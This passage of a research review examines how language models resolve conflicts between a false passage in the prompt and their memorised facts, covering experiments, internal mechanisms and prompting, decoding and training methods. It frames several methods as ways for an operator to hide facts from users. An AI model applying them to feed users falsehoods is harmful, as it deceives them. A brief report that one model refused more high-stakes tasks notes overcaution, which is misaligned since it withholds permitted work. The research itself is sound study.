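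Qwen3-32B is an exception. It kept the real capital in 11 percent of cases for the least mentioned countries and 9 percent for the most mentioned, with no trend in between. Qwen3-14B showed no trend either, but with this wording it never kept more than 2.4 percent of capitals in any group, which left little room for frequency to make a difference. The version of the 14B model without later training kept between 21 and 32 percent and also showed no trend, so a low rate can't explain the result there. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 models learned from about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have stored even obscure capitals firmly. Or the frequency of names in ordinary text may be a poor guide to what Alibaba put in the training data. If the first explanation is right, the fame of a fact will matter less as training sets grow, and operators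 won't be able to count on obscure facts being easy to hide.

The fame of the substitute has a less certain effect. Longpre and colleagues replaced people's names with those of more and less popular people, and T5 followed the passage more often when the new name was popular. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Yu's team found the opposite for capitals, where the model kept the real city more often when the false one was more common. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which result is more general.

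Frequency presumably matters because it makes a model more confident in its answer, and the probability the model gives to its closed-book answer is a more direct measure of that confidence. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this probability in *ClashEval*, an early test with more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. They altered the correct answer in each supporting document, sometimes slightly and sometimes grossly. Six then-leading models, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60 percent of the time. They did so more often when they had given their own answer a low probability, and less often when the document's answer was far from the correct one.

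Jeripity Venkata's data support this. When the prompt repeated its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted a contradicting one in 83 percent of cases where the earlier answer was wrong and 57 percent where it was right. It therefore kept right answers more often than wrong ones, perhaps because it had learned the true facts more firmly. The gap was small or absent in the other four models he tested. He also found no relation between how often a fact's Wikidata entry had changed and how much models resisted a contradicting answer. But his questions were mostly about the makers of books and films, where an edit seldom means that the answer has changed.

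A model is more likely to keep the original answer when the substitute is absurd than when it is believable. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, such as making the United Nations the guardian of the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. When the original answer was a date or number and the substitute was a name, T5 restated the original at least 83 percent of the time on questions from its training set. It restated the original much less often on questions whose answers it had not seen in training, which is consistent with having no memory of those answers.

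*Task Matters* compared believable and absurd contradictions of the same belief. For a model that believed debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the believable passage attributed them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2 percent of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 percent if the contradiction was absurd, and 33.7 percent if it was believable. But when models were told to use only the passage, they did not reliably follow believable passages more often than absurd ones. Plausibility seems to make a passage harder to ignore without making it easier for a model to answer from it when told to.

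### Model size and post-training

On average, larger models rely more on memory. In Longpre and colleagues' test, T5's memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Across Fouilhé and colleagues' 31 models, the rank correlation between size and remembered answers was 0.53 overall, 0.48 for capitals, and about 0.8 for authors, company founders and athletes' sports. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated.

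The higher figures are partly due to larger models having learned more facts. Pythia's closed-book accuracy across all six kinds of fact rose from 13 percent in the smallest version to 53 percent in the largest. The lower figure for capitals is a fairer estimate because most of the models had learned them. Du and colleagues filtered out unknown facts and still found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models (from Meta and Google) were generally harder to persuade. The chat versions of Qwen3 were about equally easy to persuade at every size, except with claims credited to other people or sources.

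This size effect nearly disappears when the passage is coherent. Given two fluent counterfactual passages, Llama2-70B had a memorization ratio of 3.0 percent on PopQA and Llama2-7B had one of 2.6 percent, although the larger model had kept its original answer more often when the passage only had names swapped. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at detecting the incoherence in a passage with swapped names. Fouilhé and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Qwen3-32B followed a bare false statement in 48 percent of cases and a fluent passage in 94 percent, while the smallest Qwen3 model went from 76 to 97 percent. An operator with a large model therefore has more to gain from writing the passage well.

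After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, hold conversations or reason before answering. This *post-training* also shifts the balance between memory and context, but not in a consistent direction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after it:

| Post-trained version | Change in share of remembered answers, all six kinds of fact | Change for capitals only |
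|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −12.7 points | −10.0 points |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +20.9 points | +41.4 points |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −5.0 points | −13.8 points |

Even these averages combine opposite effects. On book authors, post-training cut the share of remembered answers by 60 percentage points in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 and raised it by 62 in the instruction-following Ministral-3 of the same size. The two Ministral versions share a company and a starting model, so the difference must come from how Mistral trained them or how they react to raw text. Fluent passages did not fully eliminate the effect. All three base versions of Ministral-3 followed them 97 percent of the time, but the Instruct versions did so only 71 to 76 percent.

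Du and colleagues found that instruction training usually made models harder to persuade. Qwen was again an exception, as the chat version of Qwen3-8B accepted false claims 18 points more often than its base version. Du and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes models attend more to instructions in the prompt, but that would seem to make them easier to persuade. Perhaps some developers train their chatbots to correct users who get facts wrong. An operator can't infer a new model's behaviour from its size or from whether it is a chatbot, and has to test the version that will be in use.

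### The task and the conversation

The task can outweigh all these influences. In *Task Matters*, conflict between the passage and the model's memory hurt performance on knowledge-intensive tasks both when models were told to use only the passage and when they were told to use only their memory. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed overall accuracy but not this pattern.

The researchers then added to the believable passages an explanation of why the earlier belief was wrong. This improved answers when the model was supposed to follow the passage and worsened them when it was supposed to rely on memory. Repeating the original passage to the same length helped about as much or more in the first case and did less harm in the second. This result and the doubled statements that changed the Pythia models' answers suggest that repetition is persuasive even when it adds no argument.

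Jeripity Venkata, an independent author, tested how much the conversation and the instructions can change the same models' answers. He gave five models 450 PopQA questions and a sentence stating a false answer to each, such as that David Nutter directed a film that Gus Trikonis directed. In one condition, the sentence came straight before the question. In another, the model answered the question first and received the sentence in the next turn. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he told the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

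| Model | False sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, changing the instruction thus shifted the rate of false answers by about 90 percentage points, far more than the fame of the fact did. In the two-turn condition, Claude followed the sentence for 95 percent of obscure subjects and 72 percent of famous ones, and GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap. With the sentence alone, fame made almost no difference for either model.

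Jeripity Venkata concludes that different rules apply in three situations. With one document, the document's quality matters most. Once the model has stated its own answer, how well it learned the fact matters most. An explicit instruction overrides both. This is a useful way to sort the earlier studies, but the experiment supports it less cleanly than he suggests. In the two-turn condition, the false sentence followed the words "New source disagrees", so the prompt contained both a notice of the conflict and the model's own answer. Either could have caused the drop. Quoting the model's earlier answer within a single prompt, without that notice, left GPT-5.5 at 98.2 percent and Claude at 94.2.

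He also kept questions that the models could not answer, although their closed-book accuracy was only 40 to 62 percent. Some of the 71 percent for DeepSeek, which knew the least, may be reasonable guessing. Differences in knowledge can't explain the whole spread between models, since Gemini knew slightly less than Llama and followed the sentence far less often when told not to. The fame effect has the same weakness, because the models presumably knew fewer of the obscure facts.

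His result for instructions to use only the document is much better than the one in *Task Matters*, where GPT-5.2 still lost about 31 points when the contradictions were absurd. The difference in tasks could explain this. His models had to repeat a name from one sentence, while GPT-5.2 had to draw conclusions from a passage that contradicted a belief it had shown it held firmly. Single-sentence tests therefore probably overstate how well models follow the document, and operators can expect more leakage when questions require reasoning.

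### Whether resisting a passage is a fault

Researchers treat a model's tendency to keep its original answer as a fault or a virtue depending on what they want from the model. Longpre and colleagues call it over-reliance on memory, but add that it may give models some protection against planted falsehoods. Xie and colleagues, whose models followed almost everything they were given, worry that such models are easy to deceive.

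For a question about the world, resisting a passage can be the sensible response. Suppose a model's memory of a fact is right with probability m and a passage of this kind is right with probability q, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the passage is

q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + m(1 − q)].

For a famous fact, the probability m that the model's memory is right might be 0.99. Suppose the probability q that the passage is right is 0.95. When the two disagree, the passage is right only about 16 percent of the time, so a careful reader would keep the original answer. For an obscure fact with m at 0.5, the same passage is right in 95 percent of disagreements. An absurd claim lowers q, which also favours memory. The effects of fame, confidence and implausibility are therefore roughly what we would expect if models weighed evidence.

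The idea that models weigh evidence does not explain the effects of wording. Neither "Of course" before the question nor a paragraph on plant cells gives a model any information about whether the passage is true, yet either can reverse its answer. Evidence-weighing also does not explain why Qwen3-14B changes its answer from Warsaw to London after one unsupported sentence. The models behave in some respects as if they were weighing evidence and in others as if they were completing a familiar pattern of text, and a single retained answer does not show which of the two produced it.

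Even when models resist for good reasons, they may do so where it helps least. Luo and colleagues placed false documents on health, psychology and economics inside realistic requests, some low-stakes, such as updating personal notes, and others high-stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. They argue that a model should become more cautious as the possible harm grows, but the five models they tested flagged the false claim about equally often at both levels. The document's plausibility mattered far more. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which are the ones a user is least likely to catch unaided. The plausibility scores came from the models themselves, so experts might have ranked the documents differently.

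The models also differed in how they responded to claims they treated as doubtful. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks than the others, whereas GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the claim. Such a correction would help someone drafting a health leaflet from a faulty document.

Keeping the original answer doesn't help a user who asked what the text says. A teacher setting a comprehension exercise, a novelist checking the details of an invented France and a lawyer summarising a witness's false statement all need the passage's answer, whether or not it is true. A model that replies "Paris" hasn't answered their question. It could instead give the passage's answer and add that the passage is wrong, which would satisfy most of them and still warn anyone who had been misled. That note would not suit an operator trying to hide the fact.

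## How the two answers compete inside the network

Given the Lyon passage and a question about France, a network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, including "Lyon" and "Paris". Some parts of the network raise the score for "Lyon" and others raise the score for "Paris", so the answer depends on their combined effect. In open-weight models, researchers can measure each part's contribution and can switch a part off to see whether the answer changes.

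### The parts of the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. The running total for a token is its *residual stream*. In the notation of Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, slightly simplified, it grows like this:

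x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ,

where x_ℓ is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what that layer's attention heads add, and m_ℓ is what its feed-forward layer adds.

An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then adds their information to the token's vector in those proportions. The network predicts the next word from the vector of the last token in the prompt, so a head that puts most of that token's weight on "Lyon" can copy "Lyon" into the prediction. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,200 heads.

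A *feed-forward layer* works on one token at a time. It compares the token's vector x with thousands of stored patterns k_j, and for each one that matches it adds a stored vector v_j:

m = Σ_j σ(x · k_j) v_j,

where σ is a function that turns the strength of a match into a multiplier. The patterns and the stored vectors are weights, so they stay the same whatever the prompt contains. Many researchers think that models keep most of their factual knowledge here. When the token is "France", the matching patterns might add information associated with Europe, the French language and Paris.

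After the last layer, the network compares the final token's vector with a vector for each word or word piece it could write next. Each comparison gives a score, or *logit*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

### Following one conflict

Jin and colleagues traced prompts of the form "The capital of France is Lyon. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models. They kept only the capitals that each model knew. They then switched off small groups of components, or blocked attention between particular tokens, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. Their results suggest three stages:

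1. In the early layers, the feed-forward layers add stored information to the names in the prompt, including "France".
2. In the early and middle layers, attention heads carry the question to the last token. The relation ("capital of") arrives first and the country follows.
3. In the later layers, some heads extract "Paris" from the enriched vector for "France", and others copy "Lyon" from the passage. Both contributions go into the same running total.

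The passage supports both the false answer and the remembered one. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking its attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made that answer less likely. A passage meant to hide a fact about France usually has to mention France, and the name is a cue for recalling the fact.

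The model can also give the original answer by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. When Jin and colleagues put a true and a false sentence about the capital in the same prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the original answer 97.6 percent of the time, mostly by copying it from the true sentence. This may partly explain why one supporting passage made such a difference in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.

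Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, measured the two scores after each layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million weights. Their prompts took the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". On average, both scores rose steadily from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and the substitute began to score higher after the fifth layer. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network in the newer models they studied.

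### From scores to an answer

Suppose that "Lyon" ends with a score of 7.5 and "Paris" with 6.0, and ignore all other words. The formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(Lyon) = e^7.5 / (e^7.5 + e^6.0) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82.

Now raise the score for "Paris" by 2, to 8.0, as might happen if the model had learned the fact better. "Lyon" falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38 percent. Software that always picks the likeliest word would switch from "Lyon" to "Paris". Only the difference between the scores matters:

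| Lead of "Lyon" over "Paris" | Probability of "Lyon" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 2.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% |

This explains why a model can follow a passage on one question and answer the next from memory. Fame may raise the score of the original answer, repetition may raise the score of the substitute, and a phrase such as "Of course" may shift either. If the two scores are close, a small shift is enough to change which answer the model gives.

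The table also shows why a prompt can't completely rule out an answer. Because e to any power is greater than zero, "Paris" always keeps some probability. To bring that probability down to one in a million, an operator would need a lead of about 13.8 on every wording of the question.

### Switching off attention heads

Jin and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible for each answer. They recorded every head's output on the original prompt, then again with the false capital replaced by a meaningless token. Next, they repeated the first run with every head fixed at its original output except one, which got its output from the second run. Any change in the two answers' probabilities had to come from that head. They called the heads that promoted the remembered answer *memory heads* and those that promoted the passage's answer *context heads*.

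Setting the outputs of one group of heads to zero moved the answers towards the other source. Across eight models with up to 13 billion weights, switching off context heads raised the share of remembered capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers from the passage from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers to questions about languages, countries and continents, though often less strongly. The researchers did not test what other abilities the models lost when these heads were switched off, and they warn that the heads may have other functions.

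Ortu and colleagues found that memory heads in the small GPT-2 favor the original fact mainly by lowering the score of the false answer in the prompt, and do little to raise the score of the true one. Two of the model's 144 heads supplied about 70 percent of the total push against the false answer, and both put most of their attention on it. Multiplying that attention by five raised the share of original answers from 4 percent to about 50. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised it from 30 percent to about 50.

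A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that a few specialised heads dominate in both models and that the ones favouring the fact work by lowering the substitute's score. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put true statements in the prompt to test whether these heads respond to falsehood or simply to repetition. The heads suppressed the copying of true answers too, so they do not seem to detect errors. Their effect varied with the subject area, especially in the larger model, and amplifying them too much made the models give answers that were neither the original nor the substitute.

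So a model may state the original fact without judging the passage wrong, because something has weakened its copying. This fits the earlier finding that irrelevant changes in wording can reverse an answer. Ortu and colleagues also found that the models they tested kept the original answer more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models weigh evidence, because a similar substitute is usually more believable. The other studies found that absurd substitutes made models keep the original, so plausibility and similarity may have separate effects.

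### Feed-forward layers and recall

If feed-forward layers supply the remembered fact, weakening some of them should make a model follow the passage more often. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using questions where the passage was right and the model's closed-book answer was wrong. It first compared activity in each layer and found that more of the stored patterns in layers 20 to 29 were active when the model's answer contradicted the passage than when it agreed. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the contradicting answers were also wrong, and the extra activity might come from the model being unsure of the fact.

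The researchers got better evidence by setting the feed-forward output of the eight layers with the largest gaps to zero. Averaged over six sets of questions, the share of answers matching the passage rose from 63.4 to 68.6 percent, and the share matching the model's wrong memory fell from 10.9 to 6.3 percent.

In a version of the method that also trained the model to prefer the passage, silencing the chosen layers reduced the share of remembered answers to 6.2 percent. Silencing random layers left it at 7.2 percent, about the same as the 7.0 percent from training alone. These differences are small, but they suggest that the reduction came from silencing those particular layers rather than from general damage to the model.

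Silencing the layers also did some general damage, so they evidently do more than hold unwanted facts. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. Before the extra training, silencing the layers raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 7.4 to 46.9, even with the passage in the prompt.

A passage can also weaken recall of the original fact before the two answers compete. The vision-model study *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* gave models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about that subject either by name or with a picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the country it remembered for 2 percent of buildings when the question named them and for 83 percent when the question used a picture. This gap varied widely between models and kinds of fact, and it was small in Gemma-3-27B.

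The researchers then blocked attention from the name in the question to the passage, and the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. Most of this shift went away when the researchers also restored the feed-forward outputs at the name to their usual values. Attention to the passage must therefore have been weakening feed-forward recall. Blocking attention made little difference with pictures.

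Researchers have proposed that a network needs more layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the early feed-forward layers have already recalled the fact. To test this, they took the picture's vectors from late in the network and inserted them at the first layer. The model then gave the remembered answer less often, in most cases at close to the rate seen when the subject was named in text. An operator who hides a fact about a politician and tests only typed questions could therefore miss leaks that occur when a user uploads a photograph.

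### A control for choosing the source

The prompts in the experiments with heads did not specify which source the model should use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, added an instruction, either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context", and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow it. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer under the first instruction and the remembered answer under the second.

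Researchers ran two versions of a prompt and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the passage's answer became likely only after layer 24, so the network seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

The researchers found that a single direction in the space of vectors after layer 16 carries much of this choice. Write h for the last token's vector and u for a vector of length 1 in that direction. They removed the instruction from the prompt and replaced h with

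h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h + cu.

The first term removes only the component of h along u. The second adds a chosen amount, c, along u. The model should answer from the passage when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6.

Setting this one number gave the right pair of answers for 83 percent of questions, compared with 95 percent for the written instructions. The same direction worked on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on the task. That model got 73 percent of pairs right, well above its score with written instructions. On the base model, the direction failed completely when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions of their own.

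The versions of Llama that followed the instructions best also showed the largest difference between the two instructions along this direction (correlation 0.908). Written instructions may therefore work partly by moving the model along it. Minder and colleagues also found that control was better when the model could copy its answer from the passage than when it had to work the answer out. They did not test an instruction to act ignorant, which rules out the remembered answer without naming another source.

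Steering a model towards the passage takes less force than steering it back to memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, collected some sentences that stated a false answer to a question and others that mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated remark. They averaged the network's vectors for each kind and took the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference should make a model treat a relevant passage as irrelevant, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

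A multiplier of 3 was enough to induce copying, whether applied at the subject, the false answer or the last token. Restoring the remembered answer took a multiplier of 30, worked only at the false answer in the passage, and made the models' text less fluent. Intervening at the last token reduced copying but didn't restore the remembered answer, presumably because the network had already incorporated the passage's answer.

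With Gemma2-2B on PopQA, restored recall peaked at 66 percent and induced copying at 34 percent, so "easier" here does not mean more successful. But the copying test was harder in one respect, because its sentences had no real connection to the question. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the context if they found one, which may partly explain the asymmetry. Farahani and colleagues used models with only 1 to 2 billion weights, and both effects were much weaker in the smallest model.

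For an operator with a false passage, an asymmetry of this kind would be good news, because the prompt pushes in the easier direction.

### Heads that serve both answers

The division into memory heads and context heads depends on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared bare false sentences with coherent false passages in Gemma-2b. It took the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a bare sentence. With a coherent passage, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. For one of them, the change went from +0.13 with the bare sentence to −0.17 with the passage.

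A head's effect depends on the vectors it receives, and the earlier layers produce different vectors for different prompts. For the same reason, interventions that work separately can cancel out when combined. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, the original answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

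Li and colleagues also showed on paper how one head could come to do both jobs. In their two-layer model, the head can attend to the answer in the passage with strength C₁ and to the subject of the question with strength C₂. It copies the passage's answer with strength C₃ and retrieves the stored fact with strength C₄. Because attention weights grow exponentially, the model gives the remembered answer when

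e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃.

If C₁ is 3 and C₂ is 2, for example, the stored fact wins only if C₄ is more than about 2.7 times C₃. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified version of this model. More training examples of a fact can increase its side of the inequality, which matches Yu and colleagues' finding that models keep frequent facts more often. Real networks have many such heads, and the strengths change with the prompt.

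No single component therefore determines whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. The late heads in GPT-2, the early suppression of recall in vision models and the control direction in Llama could all be parts of one process, or models could handle different prompts in different ways. Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, tested on questions that can be answered in one or a few words. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude, and an explanation that fits a one-word answer may not fit an answer that follows pages of written reasoning.

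### Outvoted facts remain in the weights

In the models that researchers have examined internally, the original fact remains even when the model answers from a passage that contradicts it. Li and colleagues show this most directly. They ran each prompt twice, recording the outputs of a few attention heads on the first run and adding scaled copies of them on the second, with negative scaling for heads that favoured the passage. They needed only four examples to choose the heads. The table shows the share of answers that gave the original fact, averaged over six kinds of fact.

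| Model | No passage | Coherent false passage | Same passage, with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1% | 0.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 83.0% |

Llama2-7B's answers suggested that it had lost almost every fact. After the intervention, the model gave as many correct answers as it did with no passage, even though the false passage was still in the prompt and the weights had not changed.

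A user of a hosted chatbot can change the scores of "Paris" and "Lyon" by adding text, rewording the question or uploading a picture, even though they can't alter the model's attention heads. The stored fact can still add to the score of "Paris", however large a lead the operator's passage gives "Lyon".

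## Getting a model to rely on the passage

Anyone who can send text to a model can increase the lead of "Lyon" over "Paris" by rewriting the prompt. Someone who runs the model can also adjust its scores before it picks each token, and someone who has the weights can retrain it. All three methods can do harm when the passage is irrelevant or false.

### Rewriting the prompt

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, presented the passage as a remark by someone called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion. A reader can often answer a factual question from memory, they reasoned, but has to read Bob's words to know what Bob thinks. A plain prompt for the French case would be:

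> Lyon is the capital of France. Q: What is the capital of France? A:

The rewritten prompt also has an opening instruction:

> Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. Bob said, "Lyon is the capital of France." Q: What is the capital of France in Bob's opinion based on the given text? A:

Du and colleagues found that reports of someone else's belief are among the least persuasive ways to state a falsehood. That finding only seems to conflict with this approach, because they asked about the world, whereas this prompt asks about the belief. Adding "Bob said" without changing the question might well make a model more likely to answer "Paris".

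Zhou and colleagues also tried *counterfactual demonstrations*, which are worked examples placed before the question. In each one the passage contains a false statement and the answer repeats it. A passage might make Malmö the capital of Sweden, for example, and the answer would be "Malmö". They used up to 16 examples, chosen for their similarity to the question. (Examples with changed labels are also a method of unlearning by prompt.)

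They tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on name-swapped passages for questions it could answer without a passage.

| Prompt | Follow rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.0% | 32.1% |
| Narrator and instruction | 79.1% | 7.9% |
| Plain, after true examples | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Plain, after counterfactual examples | 86.9% | 6.5% |
| Narrator and instruction, after counterfactual examples | 90.9% | 2.8% |

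The counterfactual examples alone did slightly better than the narrator prompt alone. True examples made the model less faithful to the passage, probably because memory and passage agree in them, so the model can imitate the examples without using the passage. When the passages were true, the rewritten prompts made almost no difference to accuracy.

The narrator prompt has had mixed results on later models. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on four open models, using questions about well-known subjects and passages with one fact altered. The prompt raised Qwen2-7B's follow rate from 24 to 58 percent but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 35.8 to 32.7 percent. Llama's retention rate also fell, so more of its replies matched neither answer.

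The same study shows that a high follow rate doesn't mean the original fact is hidden. On name-swapped Natural Questions, adding "based on the given text" to the question raised the share of Llama-3 replies containing the substitute from 60.7 to 86.3 percent, but 55.9 percent of replies with that wording still contained the original. These shares total 142 percent, so at least 42 percent of the replies named both answers.

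Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested a stricter prompt on six open models, four of them from the 2025 Qwen3 family. The ordinary prompt told the models to answer using the passage, while the strict prompt told them to use only the passage, even if it contradicted their own knowledge. The strict prompt raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3 on name-swapped questions, and from 63.6 to 64.8 on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test in which the passage supports a false option.

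These gains are small. Results from Jeripity Venkata and *Task Matters* suggest that, on newer hosted models, such an instruction is enough when the model only has to repeat a name, but not when it has to reason from an absurd claim.

### Adjusting the scores

*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without. It then combines the two scores for each possible token:

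adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context.

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary behaviour. Suppose the model leans slightly towards "Paris" with the Lyon passage in the prompt, and strongly towards it without the passage:

| | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the passage | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Score without the passage | 4.0 | 0 |
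| Adjusted score, a = 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25 |

"Lyon" is now the more likely answer. If we consider only these two words, its probability rises from 38 to 78 percent. The passage had already lowered the score of "Paris" by 2 and raised that of "Lyon" by 1.5, and the formula increases each change by half. "Lyon" leads "Paris" by −0.5 + 3.5a, so any a above one seventh would have reversed the answer.

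Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for conflict questions. On name-swapped passages, the share of exactly correct answers from LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. The 11-billion-weight version of FLAN-T5, a Google model that had already trained on Natural Questions, rose much less, from 73.0 to 77.1 percent. Lee and colleagues' six newer models gained 7.8 points, averaged over name-swapped questions and FaithEval.

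The context can also be an instruction. Shi and colleagues asked models to finish "Better late than" with the word "early", and the adjustment raised LLaMA-30B's success on such tasks from 25.8 to 50.6 percent. That instruction includes the word the model should produce. It is less clear which words the adjustment would make more likely with an instruction like "Answer as if you did not know the capital of France", which doesn't specify an answer.

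If a is too large, the method can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the passage truthfully says that Paris, on the Seine, is the capital of France. "Paris" might score 5.0 with the passage and 4.0 without it, while "Seine" scores 3.5 with it and 0 without it. At a = 0.5, "Paris" still wins by 5.5 to 5.25, but at a = 1, "Seine" wins by 7 to 6. The formula favors words whose scores the passage raised, and the passage may add little to the score of an answer the model already knew.

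Lee and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B who played Zooey in a film and gave it a passage that read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model answered correctly under ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with the adjustment at a = 1. On passages that agreed with the facts, this setting lowered scores by 2.1 points on average across the six models and by 6.2 points for Llama. Doubling a to 2 increased the average drop to 7.7 points.

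In practice, even a useless passage shifts the scores. If an irrelevant passage left them unchanged, it would do no harm, because (1 + a)s − as = s. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and confidently without a passage, and added passages that should not have changed the answer. For a question about when the United States normalised relations with China, the added passage included a reference to an announcement in 1978. The answer changed from the correct date, January 1, 1979, to 1978 even without the adjustment. Another passage contained the correct answer to a question about who took over the role of Dumbledore, Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding kept that answer, but context-aware decoding switched to Richard Harris, the first actor in the role.

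Tao and Agrawal address this by keeping the no-passage answer whenever the two sets of probabilities are close and the model is confident without the passage. This helped in their own tests, but in Lee and colleagues' comparison it beat ordinary sampling by only about 0.2 points, averaged over conflicting and ordinary passages. It also suits a search assistant better than an operator hiding a fact, because by design it falls back on the model's memory when the Lyon passage doesn't cover a question.

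Lee and colleagues instead separate the effect of the passage from the effect of the instruction. They run the model with the full prompt, with an unrelated passage substituted, and with the instruction reversed to tell the model to ignore the passage. To the full prompt's log-probabilities, they add half of the difference from the unrelated-passage run and all of the difference from the reversed-instruction run. Swapping the passage typically changed the model's predictions about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so amplifying its effect did less harm in other cases.

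This version gained 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took 3.1 times as long to run as ordinary sampling. Combining it with the strict instruction brought the name-swapped score to 66.8.

None of these methods works through an interface that returns only text. Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply their method to GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2, which also lost correct answers when given unhelpful passages.

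### Training on conflicts

Someone with access to the weights can suppress feed-forward layers, as ParamMute does, but most methods retrain the model on questions whose passages contradict what it learned in training.

DisentQA, by Neeman and colleagues, trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. For a passage that moved Ukraine's borders to Brazil, the target output was "Brazil" followed by "Ukraine". The training data included about 85,000 questions with their real passages, 31,000 with name-swapped passages, 85,000 with empty passages and 85,000 with random ones. For empty and random passages, the target answer from the passage was "unanswerable".

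Accuracy on altered passages rose from 66.8 to 84.9 percent, while accuracy on real ones fell from 79.3 to 78.1. A version that gave only the passage's answer did equally well, so giving a second answer did not make the model more faithful. An operator hiding Ukraine would want the single-answer version anyway, because the two-answer version prints the hidden fact.

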